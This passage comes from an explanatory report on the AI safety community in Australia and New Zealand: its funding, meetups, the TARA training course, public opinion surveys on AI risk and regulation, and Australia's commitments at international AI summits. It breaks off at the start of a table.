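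Researchers who want to work explicitly on safety often depend on overseas money. Lazar's ARC fellowship, worth about $1 million, funded a project on legitimate power called *Automatic Authorities*. In 2024 he won four foreign grants worth just over US$2 million, two of them for "sociotechnical AI safety", which studies AI systems together with the people and institutions around them. He deferred one of these, worth US$500,000, until he had left Australia for Johns Hopkins. Timaeus, which is outside the university system, started with a budget of US$145,000 in October 2023 and had about US$2.5 million for 2025.

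AI companies also support this research. OpenAI gave Lazar and his colleagues US$50,000 to work on a "moral conscience" for AI agents. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) reports that Anthropic has agreed to collaborate on research with Australian academic institutions. Such agreements can give researchers access to models they could not otherwise study, but they also make them partly dependent on the companies whose products they assess.

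## Local communities and training programmes

In Sydney or Melbourne, someone who wants to work on AI safety can start at a free meetup and then take a part-time technical course while keeping their job. Auckland has only small discussion groups, so people there depend more on online courses. Finding paid work is the hard part in all three cities, because few local organisations employ AI safety specialists and many of the openings are in London or the San Francisco Bay Area.

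### AI Safety Australia and New Zealand

AI Safety Australia and New Zealand (AISANZ) is the region's main community group. Yanni Kyriacos and Chris Leong started it in about 2021 and together usually spent less than ten hours a week on it. In May 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund with roots in effective altruism, began paying Kyriacos to run it full-time. Kyriacos (2025) reported in a funding appeal that more than 350 people had come to monthly meetups in six cities, and that the newsletter had grown from 118 subscribers to 454. Kyriacos had also given about 45 people career advice by phone or video.

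The grant ran out in May 2025, and Kyriacos warned that AISANZ would have to rely on volunteers unless it raised US$121,070 for another year. He later left to run a training course, described below. By 2026 the group had a new director, Michael Kerrison. According to a funding request on Manifund, it also had a six-figure sum over 18 months from Coefficient Giving, the American foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

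### Groups in Sydney, Melbourne and Auckland

Sydney has had shared offices for AI safety since early 2025, when AISANZ launched the Sydney AI Safety Hub with eight desks at the University of Sydney. In *Bridge funding for the Sydney AI Safety Hub (SASH)*, Kyriacos put the cost at US$31,002 a year. The Gradient Institute, Good Ancestors and two AI security companies had all expressed interest in using the hub, so newcomers might meet possible employers there. Sydney AI Safety Space's *Sydney Watch Party* (2026) advertises another office, in the inner suburb of Chippendale, which is free to anyone interested in AI safety.

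AI Safety Melbourne welcomes people with any level of experience to dinners, talks and hackathons. People can also enter the field through the city's effective altruism groups. Zac Broeren led the University of Melbourne group from 2022 to 2024, then took a technical safety course that he now helps to manage.

The Auckland AI + Society Discussion Group's web page lists 23 members and no upcoming events. Members read about a topic before each one-hour monthly session, then spend half the session telling each other what they learnt and the other half discussing it. A similar page for the AI Safety Auckland Reading Group lists 13 members.

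The AI risk and ethics group in Christchurch, a much smaller city than Auckland, grew from nothing to more than 350 members in six months. Emma Humphrey, an AISANZ organiser there, held more than 25 events in that time. This growth, like that of AISANZ after May 2024, suggests that a committed organiser with some pay matters more than the size of the city. Membership may overstate participation, though, because joining an online group is much easier than attending events.

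### The Australian AI Safety Forum

The Australian AI Safety Forum is the community's largest regular event. The Gradient Institute organised the first one in Sydney in November 2024, and about 90 people attended. Longterm Wiki's *Gradient Institute — Australian AI Safety Forum* records a US$20,000 grant for it from Open Philanthropy. Other supporters included Timaeus and the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute, according to Gradient Institute (2024).

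The federal industry department was a sponsor of the second forum, held on 7 and 8 July 2026. Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2026* (2026) invited people without technical training as well as researchers. A software engineer who used AI at work wrote in *Takeaways from the Australian AI Safety Forum* (2026) that they left the forum with a clearer idea of the field's main problems. The forum is probably most useful to newcomers as a chance to meet researchers and officials who would otherwise be hard to reach.

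### PauseAI Australia

PauseAI Australia, the local branch of an international protest movement, wants a treaty to pause the development of frontier AI. Its volunteers, who need no technical skills, put up posters, run stalls and question politicians at public events. The group says it held its first protest in 2023, at a Melbourne event where OpenAI's Sam Altman was speaking.

The local PauseAI group is still very small. According to PauseAI (2026), its petition to the House of Representatives in September 2025 collected 168 signatures, and its newsletter had 70 subscribers the following January. It has done better by contacting politicians directly. The group says that emails from volunteers and a question at a town hall meeting led five politicians to sign an international statement against building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until there is broad agreement that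 it is safe. PauseAI also lists the AISI, which it had campaigned for, among its successes, but much larger organisations had campaigned for one too.

### How TARA trains researchers

The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) is a part-time course for people who already program well. Kyriacos created it at AISANZ for those who could not take a month or more off work to train overseas. He asked for US$14,901 in *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, and Ryan Kidd, an Australian who jointly runs the research training programme MATS, paid the full amount. The first course ran in Sydney and Melbourne from 1 March to 31 May 2025.

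TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* reports that the programme's organisers received 46 applications and chose 21 people without interviews or coding tests. Those accepted included software engineers, students and academics. Each paid a bond of A$150, and anyone who attended at least 10 of the 14 Saturdays and completed a project got back A$165.

Saturday sessions ran from 9.30 am to 5 pm and began with a one-hour lecture. Participants then worked through programming exercises in pairs, changing partners each week. Some found that a partner with very different skills slowed them down. A teaching assistant, Dan Wilhelm, helped remotely. Participants also studied on their own for nearly three and a half hours a week.

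The material came from ARENA, a selective five-week full-time course in the United Kingdom:

- Weeks 1–3: how neural networks learn, and the programming needed to build them.
- Weeks 4–8: transformers and mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts inside a network do.
- Weeks 9–11: evaluations, which test what a model can do and how it behaves.
- Weeks 12–14: a research project.

The full ARENA course would have taken 25 weeks at this pace, so the organisers left out reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. They added it for 2026. In the projects, one participant tried to remove knowledge of biological weapons from a language model and began turning the work into a paper. Broeren altered the internal workings of a chess-playing model to see how its behaviour changed.

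The course cost A$18,880, or A$899 for each of the 21 people who started. A 22nd participant would have added only about A$382, because the teaching assistant would have cost the same. But both venues were free, and the organisers either volunteered or were paid from other grants. According to TARA, the course would otherwise have cost much more.

TARA has since become a separate programme and expanded across Asia. It accepted about 75 people in six cities for its first round of 2026. For the second round, TARA's *One week left* (2026) listed Auckland among 12 possible locations and offered teachers A$80 an hour. The final choice of cities depended on the number and quality of applicants.

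### What TARA's results can show

Nineteen of TARA's 21 participants (90%) finished, which is impressive for a course that took up every Saturday for three months. On average, they estimated a 42% chance of completing the ARENA curriculum on their own. The two figures are not quite comparable, because TARA covered only part of that curriculum and people may misjudge what they would have done without help.

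Employment is harder to assess. Six months after the course, TARA reported that 29% of participants had won places in other competitive fellowships and 29% had moved into AI safety jobs. After a year, 9 of the 15 graduates it had tracked had done one or the other, and TARA advertises this 60% rate. The rate for all 19 graduates could be anywhere from 47% to 68%, depending on the four it had not tracked. Because the 60% includes fellowships, it does not show whether TARA met its original target of more than half moving into AI safety roles within a year.

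It also cannot show how many of the nine owed their position to TARA. The course attracted people who were already good programmers and keen to work on safety, and some would have entered the field without it. If five of the 15 would have done so, TARA would account for four of the nine, at a cost of about A$4,700 each, excluding the organisers' time. If eight would have, it would account for only one, at nearly A$19,000.

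A comparison group would narrow this down. The organisers could follow up the 25 people they rejected in 2025, but these were presumably weaker candidates on average. A better test would be to admit borderline applicants to a future course by lottery, then compare the careers of those admitted and those rejected a year later. With groups this small, it would take several rounds to learn much.

### Fellowships and workshops in policy

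People can enter AI safety through policy work as well as technical research. Over the summer of 2024–25, Good Ancestors and the nonprofit Arcadia Impact ran a fellowship in which seven people wrote two policy papers. Good Ancestors' *AI Governance Summer Fellowship* summarises both.

In one paper, the fellows proposed that Pacific Island states form a voting bloc on AI safety, similar to their alliance on climate change. These countries are vulnerable to AI risks, but each has a vote in bodies such as the United Nations, and acting together on climate change has given them far more influence than their size would suggest. A bloc seems a feasible way to shape international norms, but it would put less pressure on AI developers, since General Assembly resolutions do not bind states or companies. The other paper proposed an Australian safety institute that could later expand into a regional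 initiative and help neighbouring countries build their own expertise.

People with only an evening to spare can attend workshops on writing submissions to government. Good Ancestors held a two-hour workshop on the mandatory guardrails on 30 September 2024, four days before the consultation closed. Its co-host, Effective Altruism Sydney, promised draft materials for people to use. An earlier event, advertised in *Have your say on the Australian Government's AI Policy*, skipped the introduction to AI risk and began with what government could do about it.

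A volunteer can realistically finish a submission in one sitting with draft materials, but officials may then receive many submissions that make much the same argument. These probably carry less weight than a submission that draws on the writer's own work. The 2026 event for the parliamentary committee on AI offered a wider range of views. AISANZ held an online panel with speakers from the Uniting Church, the Gradient Institute and the advocacy group Global Shield as well as Good Ancestors, and 26 people signed up to watch it together in Chippendale.

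### Time zones and travel

Time differences complicate even online meetings. Good Ancestors scheduled two online sessions to tell Australians overseas about jobs at the AISI. The first, at noon in Sydney, was at 5 pm the previous day in San Francisco but 1 am in London. The second, at 8 pm in Sydney, was at 9 am in London but 1 am in San Francisco. An Australian who works remotely for a team spread across both cities will therefore often have meetings at night.

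Travel is expensive too. Kyriacos estimated that flying participants in and housing them for an intensive course would have cost five to ten times as much as TARA's Saturday format. In New Zealand, AISANZ organised the country's first AI safety conference, in Christchurch in 2026, and sought US$5,000 to help 16 academics, researchers and policy specialists attend. Each needed only about NZ$500, but students had no conference budgets and government austerity had cut public servants' budgets. The organisers expected few people from Auckland or Wellington to attend without the grants.

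### Whether it is a loss when trained people leave

Australians can get US and UK work visas fairly easily, as Kidd pointed out when he funded TARA. About 12 Australians had been through MATS by late 2024, making up roughly 4% of its alumni, more than ten times Australia's share of the world's population. TARA has not published how many of its graduates moved overseas, so the scale of the loss is unknown.

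One argument that emigration is a loss is that Australia has few specialists. When the AISI was recruiting, Good Ancestors warned in *Join the founding team* that the Australian talent pool was smaller than people thought, and that global technology companies were already competing for it. When specialists leave, the local community also loses potential mentors and founders. Kyriacos had told funders that TARA could help staff a future Australian institute, but graduates who settle in California do not contribute to that goal.

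Emigration may still be a gain for Australia. If the danger comes from AI developed overseas, a researcher at a frontier developer there may do more to protect Australians than they could in Sydney. Emigrants can also help from a distance. Kidd, who gained his doctorate at the University of Queensland, paid for the first TARA course and for two months of the Sydney office. Nelson Gardner-Challis helped to run that course, worked on a project for the UK's AI Security Institute, and still advises TARA. These examples are encouraging, but the community's own accounts would leave out people who lost touch.

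Whether graduates' emigration matters depends largely on who funds their training. A foundation that wants to reduce catastrophic risk worldwide has little reason to care where graduates work, provided they work on safety. Kidd noted that some might use their training to make AI more capable instead. An Australian government that funded the course to build local expertise would have good reason to want graduates to stay. So far foreign philanthropy and volunteers have supported most of this training, so emigration has cost Australian taxpayers very little, though Australia may still have lost people it could not easily replace.

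### Local jobs since 2025

The AISI has created the clearest new openings, advertising for a general manager, a head of research and testing, and several research scientists, engineers and risk specialists, most with a closing date of 18 January 2026. Staff can work from anywhere in Australia, but the institute accepts only Australian citizens, which excludes most people in Auckland. Senior research scientists needed at least five years of empirical research experience, far more than a typical recent TARA graduate would have. Risk specialist jobs required less technical experience.

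Good Ancestors offered to help applicants with practical problems such as a partner's visa or the move back to Australia. The institute's head, Kate Conroy, earned her doctorate in philosophy at Rutgers University in the United States and later advised the Queensland government on the risks of AI, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute* (2026). She remains head of responsible AI at the Royal Australian Air Force.

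There are still few main employers outside government. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists the Australian bodies whose researchers contributed to an international exercise on testing models in different languages: CSIRO's Data61, the Gradient Institute, UNSW's AI Institute, and the security companies Harmony Intelligence and Mileva Security Labs. Overseas AI companies have also opened offices in Australia since 2025, but there is little public evidence that these have created safety research jobs. The offices could employ sales and government relations staff while the companies' researchers stay in San Francisco or London.

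## What surveys say about public concern and support for regulation

Australia's AI safety groups are small, so their members often cite opinion surveys as evidence that the wider public agrees with them. Surveys measure four things that advocates tend to run together:

- Awareness: whether people have heard of AI tools, laws or institutions.
- Worry: whether they expect AI to do harm.
- Trust: whether they would rely on an AI system or the company behind it.
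- Support for a rule: whether they want government to do something specific.

A person's answer to one survey question about AI may not reveal their answers to others. A nurse, for example, might fear losing her job to AI, trust the software that reads her patients' X-rays, want compulsory labels on fake videos, and never have heard of the AISI.

OpenAI disclosed the Medicare breach in September 2026 (The Straits Times, *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system*, 2026). No prominent Australian poll on AI appears to be more recent, so the latest published figures predate the event most likely to have changed them.

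### Awareness of what government has done

Few Australians have heard of the institutions that advocates argue about. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports a Talbot Mills online survey of 2,010 adults, conducted between 20 and 28 January 2026 with quotas for age, gender and region. Only 4% recalled the government announcing anything about AI in the previous few months. When another question named the AISI and the National AI Plan, both about two months old, 9% said they had heard of the announcements.

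The questionnaire then described the institute as a way to keep people safe by building expertise, coordinating government and supporting regulators. After reading this, 57% of respondents thought it would be effective. The description did not mention that the institute cannot fine anyone, so the figure mostly measures how people react to a favourable summary.

Awareness of the law is just as low. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, found that 90% of Australians were unaware of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their country, and only 30% thought current laws and safeguards were adequate. Because many people were judging rules they didn't know about, their answers are good evidence that Australians do not feel protected, but not evidence of which laws have gaps.

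The University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG collaborated on that study. It surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, using representative sampling, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Australia Lags in Trust of AI Despite Growing Use*.

### Worry about AI in general

Pollsters often ask whether AI does more harm than good, and the share of Australians who choose the more negative answer ranges from 46% to 65%. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a text-message poll of 3,543 adults that asked whether AI creates more problems than it solves. For *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), the Lowy Institute, a foreign policy think tank, asked people to weigh AI's potential benefits and risks to society. The Safe AI Campaign asked a similar question, as did University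 of Melbourne researchers, whose Australian results appear in the university's report with KPMG, *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

| Survey | Date | Risks or problems greater | Benefits greater | Neither or unsure | Gloomier share of those who chose a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roy Morgan | October 2025 | 65% | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| Lowy Institute | 2026 | 64% | 34% | 2% | 65% |
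| University of Melbourne and KPMG | November 2024 to January 2025 | 46% | 30% | 24% | 61% |
| Safe AI Campaign | January 2026 | 46% | 33% | 21% | 58% |

Most of the difference comes from respondents who did not take a side. Without them, the range narrows to 58–65%. Advocates can cite the first two surveys to say that "most Australians" think the risks are greater, while critics can cite the other two to say that fewer than half do.

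Changes in opinion are easier to detect when a survey repeats the same question. The share of Australians who told the Lowy Institute that AI's risks outweigh its benefits rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in 2026. Lyons-Jones, who oversees the poll, reports the same trend across ages, incomes and levels of education. Roy Morgan's figure rose by eight percentage points between 2023 and 2025. The Safe AI Campaign's figure stayed at 46% over the much shorter period from August 2025 to January 2026.

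Small changes in wording also affect the results. When Roy Morgan (2025) asked 1,413 people about AI's effect on them personally, 61% said it created more problems than it solved, four points fewer than for AI overall. People may be reacting partly to what they have heard about AI's effects on others.

People can worry about AI without considering it a priority. In the Safe AI Campaign's survey, 68% of people called AI an important issue to them, but it ranked only eighth of ten mostly technological issues. Digital privacy ranked first, with 87%.

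### Agreement about extinction and unprompted concern

The Survey Assessing Risks from AI (SARA), run by University of Queensland researchers, contains the figures that catastrophic-risk advocates find most useful. For its first wave, the researchers surveyed 1,141 adults between 18 January and 5 February 2024, using an online panel with quotas for gender, age and state. They then used a statistical model to adjust the results to the census. The university's *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* reports that about 80% agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war.

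Far fewer people in the same survey, about one in three, thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Roy Morgan found that 25% saw a risk of extinction within 20 years, up from 20% in 2023. People can sensibly want to prevent a disaster they think is unlikely, but it is easy to agree that preventing one should be a priority when they don't have to say what they would give up for it.

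The Safe AI Campaign asked people to describe in their own words what was likely to be AI's biggest risk. Only 10% named loss of control or misaligned AI, compared with 22% for job losses and 15% each for misinformation and privacy. But when asked how concerned they were about AI becoming conscious and surpassing human control, 68% said they were very or moderately concerned. This was the second-lowest figure among the 17 concerns listed.

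Both figures have limits. The open question allows only one main answer, so it misses people who fear loss of control but fear unemployment more. The list presents dangers that people may never have considered, and its mention of consciousness adds a separate idea that someone could find either frightening or silly. The 10% figure is probably more useful to an advocate who wants to know what will persuade voters, because voters rarely have a list of risks in front of them.

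The open answers are also discouraging for some human rights advocates, because only 2% named bias and unfair decisions, the kind of harm closest to Robodebt. People mostly named jobs, fakes, privacy and crime, the AI issues they are most likely to have encountered in the news or at work.

Surveys have also produced different rankings of government priorities for AI. In 2024, SARA's respondents chose preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes more often than any other priority. *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that respondents to a May 2026 survey by the Tech Policy Design Institute, a Canberra think tank, put privacy, jobs and misinformation first. SARA's category is broad and could include a cyberattack or a failed power grid, so some people who chose it may not have been thinking about extinction.

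Other polls show strong concern when they ask about specific threats. The Essential Report (2025) found that 67% of participants were concerned about self-aware AI. In July 2025, 77% of people surveyed for the ANU's National Security College rated the use of AI to attack Australians as a major or moderate threat, the highest figure for any of 15 threats, according to Startup Daily (2025). That threat involves people misusing AI, so the result is weak evidence of whether Australians expect a machine to escape control.

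### Trust in systems and in companies

Australians seem to trust AI systems more than the companies that make them. Gillespie and colleagues found that 36% were willing to trust a range of AI applications. In *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, Noetel (2026) reports that only 23% of the 933 people surveyed in SARA's second wave trusted technology companies to ensure AI safety. The technical report for that wave is dated 26 November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026).

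The privacy regulator got an even lower figure, with 4% of 1,511 people saying they felt they could trust AI companies, according to Cyber Daily's *Australians' faith in AI is almost non-existent* (2026). Digital Watch Observatory's *Australian privacy concerns rise as trust in AI companies falls* (2026) reports that only 3% trusted social media companies, while health service providers and federal agencies were trusted most. A privacy survey makes people think about their personal data, and someone who would never give an AI company their medical records might still use its chatbot to plan a holiday.

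People can also think AI is reliable without trusting the companies that build it. In January 2026, 60% of respondents told the Safe AI Campaign that AI's answers were mostly or highly reliable, but 62% thought technology companies were more likely to be pursuing profit at any cost than putting proper guardrails in place. If these views are typical, making a chatbot more accurate would do little to improve its developer's reputation.

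### Support for particular rules

A large majority of Australians support AI regulation in general. Gillespie and colleagues found that 77% thought it was necessary, and the Tech Policy Design Institute found that 85% supported government oversight. These figures don't show whether Australians want an AI Act, because someone could support regulation but want the government to enforce existing laws. Gillespie and colleagues also found that 80% expected oversight by government and existing regulators. In the institute's survey, 49% preferred sector-specific rules, alone or combined with an AI Act, to a single standalone law.

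The Safe AI Campaign offered people three approaches:

- "Strict rules that limit risk, even if it slows innovation"
- "A balanced approach", with clear rules to protect people that still allow innovation
- "Minimal rules", with regulation only if issues arise.

Respondents preferred the balanced approach (53%) to strict rules (36%), probably because it appears to offer protection without any drawback. Participants in earlier research by the Minderoo Foundation (2025), the philanthropic organisation behind the campaign, mostly wanted rules that protected the public, especially children, without harming Australia's competitiveness.

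The campaign then asked people who had chosen the balanced approach which way they leaned, "even if only slightly". The headline figure of 69% combines those who leaned towards strict rules with those who had chosen them at first. About three in five of the balanced group must have leaned that way, so the 69% includes many people who had initially chosen the balanced approach over strict rules.

The usual margin of error for a percentage is:

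1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the result and *n* is the number of people surveyed. For 69% of 2,010 people, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31 / 2,010), or about 2 percentage points, which gives a range of 67% to 71%. With random samples, ranges calculated this way contain the true figure 95 times in 100. This sample was not random, and the formula does not account for errors from online recruitment or the effects of question wording. Removing the middle option, for example, raised support for strict rules by 33 points, about 16 times the margin.

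Between August 2025 and January 2026, support for strict rules rose from 28% to 36% when respondents were offered all three options, and from 64% to 69% when they were offered only two. Both increases suggest that opinion moved towards regulation, whichever version of the question better measures the level of support.

SARA's 2025 wave also asked people to choose between two worries about AI regulation. Noetel reports that 74% worried that government would regulate too little and 26% that it would regulate too much, with no option for those who thought the balance was about right. In the same survey, 80% supported delaying advanced AI by ten years if this cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%. That is strong evidence that people will accept delay in exchange for safety, but a real government could not promise a tenfold reduction in risk. Support for a particular treaty or licensing scheme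 might be much lower once people heard its cost and its chance of working.

The "4,000 times" in the title of Noetel's article compares the safety of commercial flights with expert forecasts, and is not a survey result. The public survey found that 94% of Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as flying, though few people would reject that standard.

According to Lagonsin, respondents who broadly understood AI were 39% more likely to back regulation than those who knew little or nothing about it. This is evidence that support for regulation does not come from ignorance. But familiarity with AI does not necessarily make people want the strictest rules. When the Safe AI Campaign removed the middle option from its survey question, 32% of current AI users preferred minimal rules, compared with 22% of all respondents.

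### Whether safety rules would increase the use of AI

Advocates often use these surveys to argue that regulation would help the economy. They reason that Australians are worried about AI, that this worry makes them use it less, and that safety rules would reassure them and so increase adoption. The evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before, but the argument appeals to ministers because it removes the apparent conflict between safety and growth.

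#### Whether worry reduces use

The first step is sound, and there is some support for the second. In the Safe AI Campaign's survey, 80% of people who did not use AI thought it was moving too fast, against 52% of those who did. Age explains part of this gap, because older people are both more worried and less likely to use AI, but it probably does not explain most of it. If worry and use were unrelated within each age group, and the campaign's four age groups were the same size, age differences would produce a gap of only about six points instead of 28.

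The remaining gap could exist because worried people avoid AI or because people become less worried after trying it. Mel Silva, Google's managing director for Australia and New Zealand, argued for the second explanation in The Nightly's *Australians use AI more than Americans and Europeans*, saying that experience was helping to shift opinions. A survey taken at a single point in time cannot distinguish between these explanations.

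Survey respondents give mixed reasons for not using AI. Noetel reports that privacy concerns were the most common reason, at 57%, followed by distrust of the companies, at 32%. ANU's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026), based on a survey of more than 3,500 people in partnership with Google, also identifies concerns about personal data, along with a lack of training and skills, which safety rules would do little to address.

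Many Australians use AI despite being wary of it. Only 30% of Australians in the Melbourne study thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share in any of the 47 countries. In early 2026, 58% of Australians aged 14 and over used AI tools in an average four-week period, according to Roy Morgan's *13.6 million Australians now use AI tools like ChatGPT, Google Gemini* (2026). The Nightly reported that Australians used AI more than Americans and Europeans did.

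New Zealand, like Australia, ranks among the lowest countries for acceptance of AI and for excitement and optimism about it, according to Crowdfund Insider. Despite this general dislike, most people in both countries say they have used or interacted with AI. In *From adoption to autonomy* (2026), by the consulting firm EY, about four in five New Zealanders said they had done so in the previous six months, slightly more than in Australia. "Interacted with" is a loose measure, since it could include asking an airline's chatbot about a lost suitcase.

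#### Whether rules would reassure people

Three surveys suggest that safeguards and strong rules would increase people's trust in AI and their use of it. Noetel reports that nine in ten Australians said safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust. Gillespie and colleagues found that 83% of respondents would be more willing to trust AI with assurances in place, and 70% of the Tech Policy Design Institute's respondents said they would use AI more under strong rules.

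All of these are predictions people made about themselves, and few would say that a safeguard would make them trust something less. The Melbourne study's assurances included following international standards and monitoring a system's accuracy, which companies could do voluntarily. An industry body that wants self-regulation could therefore use the result as readily as a campaigner who wants an AI Act.

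The Tech Policy Design Institute's *Earning trust* divided the public into four groups. The largest, at 45%, were "regulation-enabled adopters", who were open to AI but waiting for clear safeguards. Another 15% were entrenched sceptics. Since other surveys found that more than half of adults already used AI, many of those who said they were waiting had probably started. They might use it more under better rules, but the potential increase is smaller than if all 45% were non-users.

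Low awareness is another difficulty, because a new law cannot reassure people who have never heard of it, and nine in ten respondents did not know of any existing rules. Regulation might instead build trust slowly by preventing scandals, which would not depend on people knowing about the law.

Researchers could test this by surveying the same Australians before and after the frontier AI legislation expected in 2027 takes effect. They could record both actual and intended use of AI, and check whether it changes more than in New Zealand. They could also run an experiment now by telling a random half of a sample about a rule that already protects them, offering everyone the same AI tool, and measuring how much each half uses it.

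#### Whether more use would help the economy

Even if rules increased use, the benefit would depend on how people used AI. Between 48% and 63% of Australian employees in the Melbourne study reported that AI had improved efficiency, quality of work, access to information or innovation at their workplace. But 57% had relied on its output without checking it, and 59% had made mistakes in their work because of it. Rules that reduced careless use could be worth more than rules that only attracted new users. This may be a better economic argument for regulation than the one advocates usually make, because it does not depend on whether people trust AI.

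Some evidence suggests that public attitudes affect new businesses. The Policymaker's *Is trust the missing lever in Australia's AI policy?* describes a cross-country study that linked moral concerns about science to fewer start-ups, and found a weaker link for practical concerns such as health. Laboratory tests for dangerous capabilities in a model may not change the mind of someone who thinks technology is undermining right and wrong.

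The economic argument also supports some rules more than others. If privacy is the main barrier, a minister could accept the whole argument, reform the Privacy Act and still not regulate frontier models. The case for testing whether a model can help build a weapon therefore has to rest on the harm that testing might prevent.

### Who pays for surveys and who cites them

Most of the organisations behind these surveys have an interest in the subject. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for SARA's 2024 wave. KPMG sells advice on managing AI, although the university team led the design, data collection and analysis of the 2025 study. *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first* (Calabrese, 2026) presents the Safe AI Campaign's survey as Minderoo's own research in support of clear rules. Sponsors can influence which questions researchers ask and which results appear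 in a headline, though this doesn't make the answers false.

The Melbourne study's lead researcher, Nicole Gillespie, saw a public mandate for stronger regulation, while David Rowlands, global head of AI at KPMG, a partner in the study, emphasised opportunities for organisations to improve their own governance, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Two years earlier, KPMG had gone further and called for an independent Australian regulator in an edition produced with the University of Queensland, according to iTnews' *Better regulation needed to drive trust in AI* (2023).

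Australians for AI Safety used the 2025 results during that year's federal election campaign to argue for a safety institute and an AI Act. Its press release, carried in Journal of Cyber Policy's *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*, quoted Alexander Saeri as saying that Australians had wanted stronger safeguards since at least 2020. The study supports that statement, but it does not show that people specifically wanted a safety institute or an AI Act.

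Researchers and allies of the unions have directed the same kind of evidence to the government's economic advisers and ministers. Noetel used SARA to dispute the Productivity Commission's view that AI-specific regulation should be a last resort. In *Government light touch regulation*, the Centre for Future Work asked whether the National AI Plan would undermine trust, and listed five earlier consultations and inquiries into AI's effects on work or the case for regulating AI.

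Ministers have found support in surveys too. At the launch of the Tech Policy Design Institute's report in May 2026, Charlton agreed that safety and adoption were not a trade-off (*Australian's attitudes to AI, trust and regulation*). He defended the government's decision not to create an AI regulator and said that every existing regulator should treat AI as its own responsibility. MLex's *Australians want safe AI they can trust, minister says* (2026) also reports this defence. The institute's finding on sector-specific rules gave him some support, but the report could have supported a minister who wanted an AI Act as well. But in November 2026, after the Medicare breach became public, the government announced a regulator for frontier AI companies.

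## International summit commitments as leverage

Advocates for a safety institute could point to surveys showing that voters wanted safer AI, but they also argued that Australia had already promised other governments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, that it would create one. Ministers eventually agreed that Australia had made this commitment, although the text it signed is much weaker than either side suggested.

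### What Australia signed

Governments have held a series of international AI summits since 2023, and Australia has put its name to the main text from each.

| Text | Date | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Signed | Joined in October 2024 |
| Seoul Declaration and Statement of Intent | 21 May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | Signed | Signed |
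| Paris statement | February 2025 | Signed | Signed |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union (EU) warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they agreed to build shared evidence about the risks and to develop policies, including tools for safety testing. In the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs the Bletchley Declaration at AI Safety Summit*, Husic said that Australia would share expertise with the institute the United Kingdom was setting up, but he did not promise an Australian one.

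At the Seoul summit, the leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration with an attached statement of intent on the science of AI safety. A larger group issued a ministerial statement the next day. In Paris, Australia signed a statement calling for AI that is ethical, safe, trustworthy and based on human rights (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign it.

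The 2026 summit in India offered advocates very little leverage. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted its nonbinding declaration. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India in Belgrade, 2026) does not mention safety institutes or catastrophic harm. On security, participants recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Seoul therefore remained the most useful summit for anyone who wanted a government body to test AI.

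### What the Seoul texts oblige a government to do

Binding duties in international law usually come from treaties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, requires its members to destroy their stockpiles and admit inspectors. A political promise has no legal force, but the government says what it will do, so others can check whether it has done it. Husic's undertaking to work with the British institute was one such promise. In a statement of shared intention, governments describe a direction they favour without saying which of them will do what.

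In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), the leaders "support existing and ongoing efforts" by participants "to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and/or other relevant institutions". Countries with no such effort under way did not promise to start one, and any country could choose a research programme instead of an institute. In the statement of intent, the leaders "commend the collective work" on such institutions and express a "shared ambition" to develop an international network, but they set no deadline or budget.

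The British hosts seem to have read the agreement similarly. The UK government's *Global leaders agree first international network of AI safety institutes* describes a commitment to work together to launch a network, rather than a commitment by each country to build an institute.

The Seoul ministerial statement is somewhat more specific. Ministers said that they planned to share good practice and test data, and to collaborate on guidelines for safety testing, through "our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions". A government could hardly carry out this plan without a body able to test advanced models, so the statement gave Australia a political reason to acquire that ability. It did not oblige Australia, legally or politically, to do so through a new institute.

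### The argument that Australia was in default

Australians for AI Safety made the Seoul texts central to its campaign before the 2025 federal election. It argued that Australia had failed to meet its commitment to create an AI safety institute, while every other signatory had met theirs. Sadler added that breaking a formal commitment set a dangerous precedent. The Strategist's *As Tensions Grow, an Australian AI Safety Institute is a No-Brainer* (2025) repeated in April that Australia was the only signatory yet to meet its commitments.

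This was clever advocacy because it avoided the hardest question in the debate. A minister who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe might still be embarrassed to have broken a promise to allies. However, the claim about the other signatories was wrong. By March 2025 they had built the following:

| Signatory of the Seoul Declaration | Institute or equivalent by March 2025 |
|---|---|
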